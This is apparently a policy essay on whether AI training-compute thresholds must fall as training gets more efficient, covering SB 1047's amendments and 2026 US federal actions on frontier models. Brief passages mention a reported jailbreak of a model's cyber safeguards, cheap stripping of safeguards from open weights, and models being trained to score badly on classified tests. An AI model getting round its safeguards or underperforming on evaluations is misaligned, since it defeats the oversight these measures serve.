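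Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI. In a paper on what could make them lose that ability, he assumes an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of computation and keeps large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. He argues that the threshold "must be lowered" if efficiency improves until someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less computation than the agreement permits.

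Lowering the threshold would not be enough for long, because as the compute requirement falls, developers could train dangerous models on groups of chips too small for governments to monitor. This worries him because governments might keep track of 59,000 chips in one place, but 150 would be much harder to find (see the last column of the table). If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model, he thinks governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible.

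The argument is conditional, and hard to fault on its own terms. If a threshold is meant to keep people from training dangerous models, and they can now train one below it, the threshold has failed. The implications for open models today depend on how much computation a dangerous model takes, which the formula doesn't give. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25. That hundredfold margin would last about four years at g = 3 and 13 months at g = 60. Nobody has shown that the actual thresholds have a margin, or how large it is, and Hooker points out that none of the policies that adopted 10^25 or 10^26 justified choosing that number over a higher or lower one.

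The starting threshold also depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett's broad definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A capable programming assistant might eventually meet the second criterion even if it couldn't hurt anyone itself. A broader definition requires a lower starting threshold, so an open-source developer could accept everything Barnett says about efficiency and still reject the threshold he would set.

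Barnett would let people keep using existing AI systems, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. But he would restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the computation needed for training falls more slowly. This would keep the threshold useful for longer, and would probably bother open-source developers more than a lower threshold would, because much of their work consists of publishing ways to do more with less computation.

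It also matters that Barnett proposes a ban on training. Under his ban, lowering the number would mean that nobody may train the harmless models above the new line. Under the system that *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends, those models would face more paperwork and testing, because crossing the line would only require a developer to notify the government and test the model. The test results would then help determine what restrictions were appropriate. A legislator who uses Barnett's argument for a lower number to set the threshold for a ban on open release would need to show why a crude measure is good enough for that purpose.

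### Whether a lower number would track the danger

Hooker doubts that training compute is a good enough measure at any level. She led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere, when she wrote her essay, so her employer had an interest in how governments regulate models. Cohere For AI turned her argument into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B scores better than Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These examples somewhat overstate the fall in computation, because computation also depends on the amount of training text, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. But they show that size is a poor guide to ability when models come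 from different years.

Distillation weakens the connection further. A developer can train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a much smaller model below the threshold. Ansari takes this example from Pistillo and Villalobos, who list it among several ways around a compute threshold. Lowering the threshold may cover the small model, but it will also cover every model trained with the same amount of compute and no such teacher. Counting the teacher's training compute toward the small model's total would be more precise, but regulators would need a clear rule for how much of it to count and a way to find out which teacher the developer used.

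A threshold on training computation also misses computation at run time. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or produces many attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. Existing methods tend to stop improving at some point, though, so someone who ran a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. The paper suggests that governments might save compute thresholds by adding a second, smaller one alongside 10^26. Counting run-time computation would make the threshold depend on how people use a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't know how much computation others will use to run it, so any such rule would have to apply to the people running it or rely on a guess about how much they will use.

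These criticisms don't all favour the open side. If distillation and longer reasoning make smaller models dangerous, a regulator has more reason to worry about models below the threshold. But the criticisms do undermine the idea that lowering the threshold by the right amount would restore the original protection. A lower threshold would still miss some dangerous models and would include many more harmless ones. Puri, cited by Ansari, similarly found that miniaturised models well below current thresholds can pose significant risks, but that simply lowering the thresholds to stop attacks with them would disrupt a great deal of legitimate academic and business work.

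President Biden's 2023 executive order already set a low threshold of this kind, a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker reports that a model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it by a factor of six, and that the models near or above the threshold did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also deliberately avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequence data below half of the training set.

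Heim and Koessler think Hooker asks too much of a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* they point out that a regulator can check how much compute a developer used with the company that supplied it. They also expect methods applied after training to help large models as well as small ones, so they think a small model is unlikely to overtake one trained with far more compute. They made that prediction in 2024, before models that reason at length were common. Even if it holds, a model can remain far behind the leaders and still become good enough to help someone build a weapon.

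### What defences could change

A lower compute requirement makes an ability available to more people, but the ability may do less harm by the time they get it. Pilz and colleagues describe how this could happen with a large company that spends enormous sums on training, a smaller company, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous ability. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has much stronger models, because it benefits from the same improvements and can also spend more.

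The gap between the first and last of these developers gives everyone else time to prepare. The large company can test its model, discover the ability and warn the government. It can also use its stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. An open model that could break into many systems today might be fairly harmless in two years if most of those systems had been repaired.

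This is why *Training Compute Thresholds* treats efficiency as setting only the upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If the aim is to hold the risk constant, and society gets better at coping with capable models, the threshold can fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. A small change to the formula shows the effect. Suppose better defences let society tolerate somewhat more capable models each year, and reaching the higher level takes d times as much computation when training methods stay the same. The threshold then becomes

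T(t) = C0 × (d / g)^t

With g = 6 and d = 2, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.1×10^25 after two years, instead of 2.8×10^24. If d equalled g, the threshold would not move. This version is only an illustration. The value of d would be even harder to measure than g, and it would differ between cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats. It could be less than 1 if attackers became more numerous or better organised.

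The hope for defence looks weakest in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Software companies can send out a repair in days, but developing, testing and manufacturing a medicine takes much longer. The large company may also fail to notice the ability in its own model. Or it may publish the weights, which would give the individual the ability immediately, without waiting for training to become cheaper.

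Open weights cannot be recalled while defences catch up, so it matters whether defences improve before a model is released. If they do, a threshold that stayed fixed will have spared many harmless models from restriction. The risk that they don't supports some margin of safety and perhaps an early reduction in the threshold for biological risks. It is a weaker reason to cut a general threshold at the full rate of g every year, which would assume that defences never improve.

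### Telling a principled reduction from a pretext

The small company in the earlier example published a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP when the threshold was 10^26. If the regulator lowered the threshold in step with efficiency gains, it would fall below 5×10^25 in about eight months at g = 3, and in less than five at g = 6. The published model could stay exempt because of its date, but a new model trained with the same compute would need permission. The regulator could truthfully say that its view of what was dangerous had not changed, even though the company had been promised a threshold of 10^26.

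As training methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year, so keeping the permitted level of capability fixed requires lowering the threshold. A promise to allow open models can therefore fix the compute threshold or the permitted capability, but not both. An advocate who tells open-source developers that models below the threshold are safe from restriction needs to say which one is fixed.

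The EU's AI Act shows that a general instruction to update a threshold settles little. It tells the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that they reflect the state of the art. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the thresholds, but keeping up with the state of the art could be a reason to raise them. *Training Compute Thresholds* interprets the Act as targeting whichever models are at the frontier at the time. The paper also suggests that the reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't change what a given amount of computation can produce. The Act contains no automatic formula, as Ansari notes, and the Commission could cite its text to justify a change in either direction.

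A formula published in advance would make a pretext for lowering the threshold easier to spot. The regulator would announce the starting threshold, the yearly rate of reduction and the adjustment dates before anyone knew which companies or models the next change would affect. If it later lowered the threshold early or by more than the formula allowed, everyone could see that it had broken its own rule and ask why.

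Publishing only C0 / g^t would not achieve this, because an official who could choose g afterwards could justify any two-year figure from 1.1×10^25 down to 2.8×10^22. The regulator would also have to fix how it measures g: which tests, which models, how many years of data, and whether a teacher model's training counts. It would be better still if someone outside the agency could repeat the calculation. The drawback of such precision is that developers may learn to influence the chosen tests, and the measure may stop tracking anything dangerous. If that happened, the threshold should no longer be used, even though anyone could still verify the calculation.

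Another possibility is to set the threshold relative to other models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker prefers to rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as governments adjust some financial limits for inflation. She warns that having to keep redefining a fixed number "creates issues with credibility".

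Relative lines like these are predictable and would leave most open developers alone, but they are a poor measure of danger. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a line at a tenth of it would be above 10^27. A line that started at 10^26 at the end of 2025 and fell in step with efficiency gains at the slowest rate would by then be at 3.7×10^24, at least 270 times lower. Both rules are public and mechanical, but the relative line could allow open release of a model that can do real harm, and the falling line could restrict one that can't. Hooker's ranking would also pick out some models every year, even if none was dangerous.

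Even for a relative threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds* says regulators should keep the power to adjust it as they learn more, and suggests they consider at least every couple of months whether it needs updating. That is sensible for a safety official because the field moves fast, but a developer whose next model will take longer than that to plan and train may feel there is no fixed threshold at all. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, since no one can write a formula today that anticipates every change in how people train models.

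When a regulator does use that discretion, several things would help an observer judge the reason it gives:

- **Size.** Efficiency can justify a cut of at most g^t. If the regulator's own published estimate is g = 3 and it lowers the line tenfold after a year, efficiency does not explain most of the change.
- **Older models.** Better training methods are no reason to restrict a model trained before they existed.
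- **Closed models.** A cheaper route to a dangerous ability is open to every developer. If the new number applies only to open models, the regulator needs a further argument about release, such as the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights.
- **Increases.** A regulator that follows the evidence should sometimes raise the line, for instance when tests show that the models just above it are harmless. If every review ends in a reduction, that is some reason for suspicion, though rapid progress could produce the same pattern.
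- **Tests.** The best evidence would be a new model below the old line that independent testers had found able to do what the line was meant to prevent.

The last of these would persuade the most people, but Barnett would object to waiting for it. He argues that nobody can see the point of no return in advance, and that governments should act before the signs are clear. If an open model is the first to provide the evidence, the evidence will come after its release. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing closed models trained with new methods, or by training one itself, and lowering the threshold for open releases once such a model shows the ability. That only works if the regulator or a cooperative laboratory finds the ability before an open developer does. Pilz and colleagues give some reason to expect this, since the developers who spend the most tend to discover new abilities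 first. But the approach could fail if one of those developers publishes its weights, or if a small team finds an efficient method that the large laboratories have missed.

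## California's SB 1047 and the power to change its thresholds

A compute threshold written into law will go out of date unless someone has the power to change it. California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks before release, and keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled.

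Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, partly in response to objections from open-source developers, and several amendments changed which models it covered or who could change its thresholds. An objection that was sound in April could be out of date by September, so it matters which version each critic was addressing.

### How the scope changed

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". It also covered models with similar performance on common benchmarks, and models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The table shows how the clause changed in later versions.

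| Version | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned models | Who could change the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance or general capability | No separate line | Only the legislature, but the performance test moved with technology |
| 16 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough computation to expect "similar or greater performance" | No separate line | As in February |
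| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's computation | Only the legislature |
| 3 July | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division for the FLOP figures; the legislature for the $100 million |
| Final, August | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | At least 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency for the FLOP figures; the legislature for both dollar amounts |

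The dollar amounts cover only computation, at average cloud prices when training starts. They would have risen automatically with inflation from 2026.

No open model then available would have crossed the 10^26 threshold. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model. That estimate of the gap was generous, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached more than a third of the threshold the following month. But unlike several of the 2023 proposals, the bill did not restrict existing models.

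### The early performance test

The version that the California Legislature printed on 16 April would have covered more models each year, even with its numbers unchanged, because it compared new models with one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a model trained with about 1.2×10^24 FLOP would match the 2024 model by 2028.

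At that rate, the bill would probably not have covered the small company's 5×10^25 FLOP model in 2024, but within a year it would have covered a successor trained with the same amount of computation. Developers who called this a moving threshold were right about the April text. Developers would also have had to guess, before training, how a model would perform on benchmarks that the bill did not name.

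On 5 June the California Legislature published a text that dropped the performance test and added the $100 million condition, so the computing threshold would rise over time instead of falling. If the price of computation halves every two years, $100 million will buy about 4×10^26 FLOP in 2028, over 300 times the April test's threshold by then. On the same assumptions, someone could match the 2024 performance standard that year for about $300,000 and publish the weights with no duties under the bill. Wiener had given open-source developers a much more dependable exemption, but safety advocates had lost the part of the bill that would have kept up with better training methods.

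### What a state agency could change

Later in June, at the committee's request, an amendment gave the regulator the power to change the bill's compute thresholds. The committee explained in its analysis why the main threshold might need to move in either direction. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator. The committee did not let the regulator change the $100 million threshold. It wrote that the legislature might have to act if dangerous models ever cost less than that.

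Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a newly trained model had to meet two conditions before the bill applied:

C > T and p × C > $100 million

Here C is the computation used in training, T is the compute threshold, and p is the market price of one operation. From 2027 the agency would have set T. If it failed to adopt a regulation, T would have stayed at 10^26 operations.

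The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million at the time, so the compute and cost conditions initially covered about the same models. At that price, the small company's model would have cost $50 million. The agency could have lowered T to 10^25, or even to zero, without bringing that model into scope. Raising T to 10^27 would have exempted a model that took 5×10^26 FLOP and cost $500 million.

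So the agency could narrow the main scope or extend it to some expensive models, but it could not extend it to cheap ones. For example, if a chip shortage doubled prices, a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP would cost $120 million, and a lower T could then cover it. The legal blog Inside Global Tech and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* both read the final clause as giving the agency no power over the dollar amounts. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi told developers below those amounts that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill would not apply to them unless another law extended it.

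SB 1047 at first set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. In the text that the California Legislature published on 3 July, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3×10^25 FLOP or more became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have changed that compute threshold to whatever level the evidence seemed to justify. It might have chosen an amount of compute that a start-up or a university could afford.

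The committee's analysis included an argument for doing so. The committee cited leaked figures, which it admitted might be unreliable, showing that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less text than the leaked figure for GPT-4. A change in behaviour need not make a model dangerous, but the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model would remain safe if others modified it using nearly a third as much computation as the original training.

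In August legislators added the $10 million condition. At 2024 prices, 3×10^25 FLOP cost about $30 million, so the agency could still have extended the bill to fine-tuning projects costing between $10 million and $30 million, but not to hobbyists or most small companies. For about two months before the amendment, critics who feared that the bill gave a regulator open-ended power over fine-tuning had read it correctly.

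### Who would have used the power

The committee noticed that it was letting one body decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It therefore put the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board with one seat for the open-source community. The Division also had to consult an advisory committee on open-source AI.

The August amendments abolished the Division and the advisory committee. The Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, and a nine-member board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The board kept its open-source member, alongside people from industry and academia and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

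The open-source member could have raised objections but would have had little power to block a change, with one vote in nine, down from one in five. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, including the open-source member, and could have dismissed any of those five at will. The agency proposing the thresholds was also part of the governor's administration, and the final text did not define who counted as a member of the open-source community. A governor determined to lower the compute thresholds could probably have assembled a board that would approve it, so the fixed dollar amounts were the better protection.

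When the agency set the thresholds, its regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. It also had to consider how much computation had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The June draft had required the regulator to target models posing the "greatest risk", but the final text changed this to "significant risk", which could cover many more models.

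A wary developer would have had reason to care about these details, because two of the bill's backers had earlier proposed much lower thresholds. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and The Future Society, which supported it, had both proposed thresholds of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the bill's. They might have asked for a lower threshold at any annual review. But even a threshold of 10^23 would have left out cheap models unless the dollar amounts also changed, and only the legislature could change those.

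Every year, the agency would also have issued binding audit rules and guidance on developers' duties. So even a developer who knew that SB 1047 covered its model could not have known what compliance would involve a few years later.

### Objections to earlier versions

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, attacked the bill's idea of a "hazardous capability" in early June. A company might be held responsible if someone used its model to do $500 million of damage, and Ng thought no developer could ensure that this would never happen. The committee removed the phrase later that month but kept the $500 million harms under the name "critical harm". His objection lost more of its force in August, when the bill was changed to require reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken that duty merely because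 a disaster followed.

In a letter the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill a "catch-22" because developers had to decide whether a model qualified for an exemption before training it, when they had nothing to test. That was a fair criticism of the exemption before training, but the chamber exaggerated when it said the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. A developer could train a model under the ordinary safety duties, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards if the results allowed. The committee responded by removing the exemption, so developers of large models could no longer escape the bill's duties by showing that a particular model was harmless.

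Open-source developers' most persistent worry was the requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown", because they could not shut down copies on strangers' computers. In February the definition covered all copies and derivatives on computers in "a person's" possession, without making clear which person. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". Yet the July text still listed "a covered model" without that limit. Legislators added "controlled by a developer" in August. Complaints about a kill switch in July therefore rested on a plausible reading of an unclear definition, but they did not fit the bill that reached the governor.

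The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, also opposed the bill because of its effects on open development. In the spring of 2024, Jeremy Howard repeated his 2023 argument that the law should govern how people deploy AI systems, not the release of models. No version of SB 1047 did that, so his objection still applied to the final text.

### What Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for

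Three of the best-known open-source organisations wrote to Wiener on 8 August, when the July text was current. They complained that the Frontier Model Division would have "broad latitude" after 2027 to decide which models the law covered (Mozilla, 2024, which published the letter with a later update). They were right about fine-tuned models, but for newly trained models they overlooked the $100 million condition, which had been in the bill for two months.

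The three groups wanted Wiener's bill to let the regulator move the thresholds and require it to relax them when the evidence allowed, although open-source groups are often described as wanting a fixed number. They expected start-ups, researchers and universities to pass the existing threshold before long, and wanted the statute to make the regulator update its criteria regularly, in consultation with academia, civil society, business and the open-source community. As models proved harmless, they said, regulators should "quickly follow suit".

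They also asked for a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance", a broader definition of open-source AI, and lighter duties for developers who could not control how others used their models. They compared these developers to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it.

The August amendments met some of these requests. They required the agency to consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community when it set the thresholds. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the disputed definition of open-source AI. But the agency had no specific duty to raise a threshold when models proved safe, and developers still had duties concerning modified versions of their models. In an update on 30 August, after the bill had passed, Mozilla asked the governor to consider the "serious harms" the bill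 might do to open source.

### Responsibility for other people's modifications

Wiener usually replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, which would exempt most smaller start-ups (Fortune, 2024). This was a good answer for developers who feared that the state would one day regulate their own small models, but a poor one for those who built on models that Meta gave away, because they depended on a company that the bill did cover.

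KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that critics feared the threat of legal action would discourage large companies from sharing open-source software with smaller ones. Maginative described a similar worry that a developer might have to pay for harm done with a version someone else had modified. Neither problem depends on the threshold changing. Even if the legislature had permanently fixed the thresholds at 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, a company above both would still have had to decide whether to publish its weights.

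The final text gave that company several things to consider:

- It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
- Its safety tests had to assess the risks from later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. People had already stripped the safeguards from open models for less than $200.
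- If it broke the law and harm followed, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, and damages as well. For a model that cost $100 million, the penalty could reach $10 million.
- A contract could not shift this liability to users in return for access to the model. The disclaimer in an ordinary open-source licence would have given little protection.

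The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described liability for models that developers "directly control", but these duties went further. The bill did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's creation or release of the model had not materially contributed. The bill's supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reaching a reasonable conclusion about its safety. The bill did not ban open-sourcing, but a cautious company's lawyers might still have preferred to keep the weights private.

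The fine-tuning amendment shows why a clearer threshold could not settle this question. According to Consumer Watchdog, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not count as a developer, and responsibility would stay with the original model's developer. The amendment protected the small company by leaving the risk with the large one, which could avoid it by not publishing its model. A lower fine-tuning threshold would have moved responsibility to the people who made the changes, many of them small developers.

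SB 1047's final definition of a derivative model listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy fine-tuned for $500, so it is unclear whether the original developer would have been responsible for what that copy did. The developer would still have had to consider such changes when testing the model before release.

### Who came round, and why the governor vetoed it

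Anthropic changed its position most visibly. In July it said it could not support the bill without amendments. By late August, after Wiener had accepted several of its suggestions, it thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk also announced his support, though he called it a "tough call". Anthropic sold access to closed models, however, so its change of mind is little evidence of whether the amendments reassured people who publish weights, and Mozilla remained unpersuaded.

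Wiener said his amendments accommodated "the unique needs of the open source community", according to Pluribus News. He also told KQED that he made the last changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state faced a large budget deficit. Both motives could be sincere, but a developer wondering how long a concession would last might reasonably care that this one was useful for passing the bill.

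The Senate approved an earlier version of the bill 32 to 1. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, the feature that best protected small open-source developers. He wrote that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he called adaptability critical. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, had also told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was too narrow.

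Opponents of the bill got the result they wanted, but the governor's reasoning gave little comfort to anyone relying on a size threshold. If cheap models can be as dangerous as expensive ones, a future law may need to cover them, and the $100 million floor would be the first provision removed. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, treated discretion differently. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the bill dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation.

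## Federal discretion over AI models in 2026

SB 1047 would have required a California agency to issue a regulation changing a published threshold before the law could cover more models. The US government used much looser powers in 2026. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two AI models without citing any published threshold. In August the White House showed companies a framework for reviewing new models but refused to publish it. The framework left out open models, but officials were already talking about adding them on the day they presented it.

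### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to general users, with safeguards meant to limit its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds.

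The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before anyone exports sensitive technology. If a company lets a foreign employee in California use controlled technology, the rules can treat that as an export to the employee's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. The company had no workable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched the two models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

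According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way to reach the underlying model's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anonymous sources also cited fears that a group linked to China might exploit the jailbreak, but the government has not confirmed this.

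The Commerce Department had not published a threshold for how much hacking ability a model could have, or how well its safeguards had to hold, before the department would step in. Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found it unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic could not. The scores alone don't prove unequal treatment, because the officials' stated worry was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials were applying the same rule to both companies or had no rule at all.

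In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Reuters saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises it, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others exploited them;
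- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second ground could cover almost anything. The agreement also applies to models Anthropic had not yet built, although the order had concerned only two models.

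The government also held back OpenAI's next model, without any formal order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not quite optimal. When OpenAI announced a general release two weeks later, a White House official denied that the administration had approved it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an executive order President Trump had signed at the start of June.

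### What Executive Order 14409 promised

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, ten days before the suspension. In late May he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft. The main change cut the government's early access to new models from up to 90 days to up to 30, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

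The review works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. As McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains, they also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level.
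3. The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.

This is a secret capability threshold. Developers could have used a model's training computation and cost to estimate whether SB 1047 covered it, but they may not know where the federal order's threshold is until officials contact them. The agencies could also lower it without anyone outside finding out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside check on errors.

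Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing the hacking tests would show attackers what the government looks for, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reason to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

The executive order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, a promise that open-source developers might value. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* lists this clause first among the order's notable features. But the clause limits only the order itself and is not a general assurance against federal licensing. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from Congress, and ten days after the executive order the department used it to require a licence for foreign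 nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic could in principle have gone on serving Americans, but in practice the requirement took the model off the market.

People also disagreed about how voluntary the review was. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that industry executives said skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it "de facto licensing". Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, complained instead that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

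Both complaints may be right. Anthropic and OpenAI need the government's goodwill, and the events of June gave them a strong reason to cooperate, but a developer with less to lose could decline.

### How the framework treated open models

On 4 August officials showed companies the framework the order had called for. People who attended or heard about the meetings described the framework to several news organisations, and their accounts largely agree. Axios' *Scoop* of that week says the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them once released.

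That last assurance is narrower than it may look, because a government has the most power over an open model before release. Excluding open models from the review protects them at that stage, but only while the exclusion lasts.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the June suspension. The Commerce Department acted because someone might get round the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities. Since people can cheaply strip the safeguards from open weights, an open model as capable as Mythos 5 would have had the same problem from the day it was released. Officials may not have thought the question urgent, because open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. But an exemption that lasts only while open models are weaker gives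 someone planning next year's model much less assurance than an unconditional one.

Officials seem to have had the second in mind. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that they told companies at the same meeting that adding open-weight models was under consideration. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion would hold "at least for now". That week the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted people around the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also opposed a formal regulatory regime, which he said would be obsolete within 48 hours.

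### WIRED's report and what followed

On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House would almost certainly revise the framework to cover more models. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes the report in detail. A White House official expected the framework to cover open models within the next few months. An open model would be subject to testing before release once it matched the "frontier" capability of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

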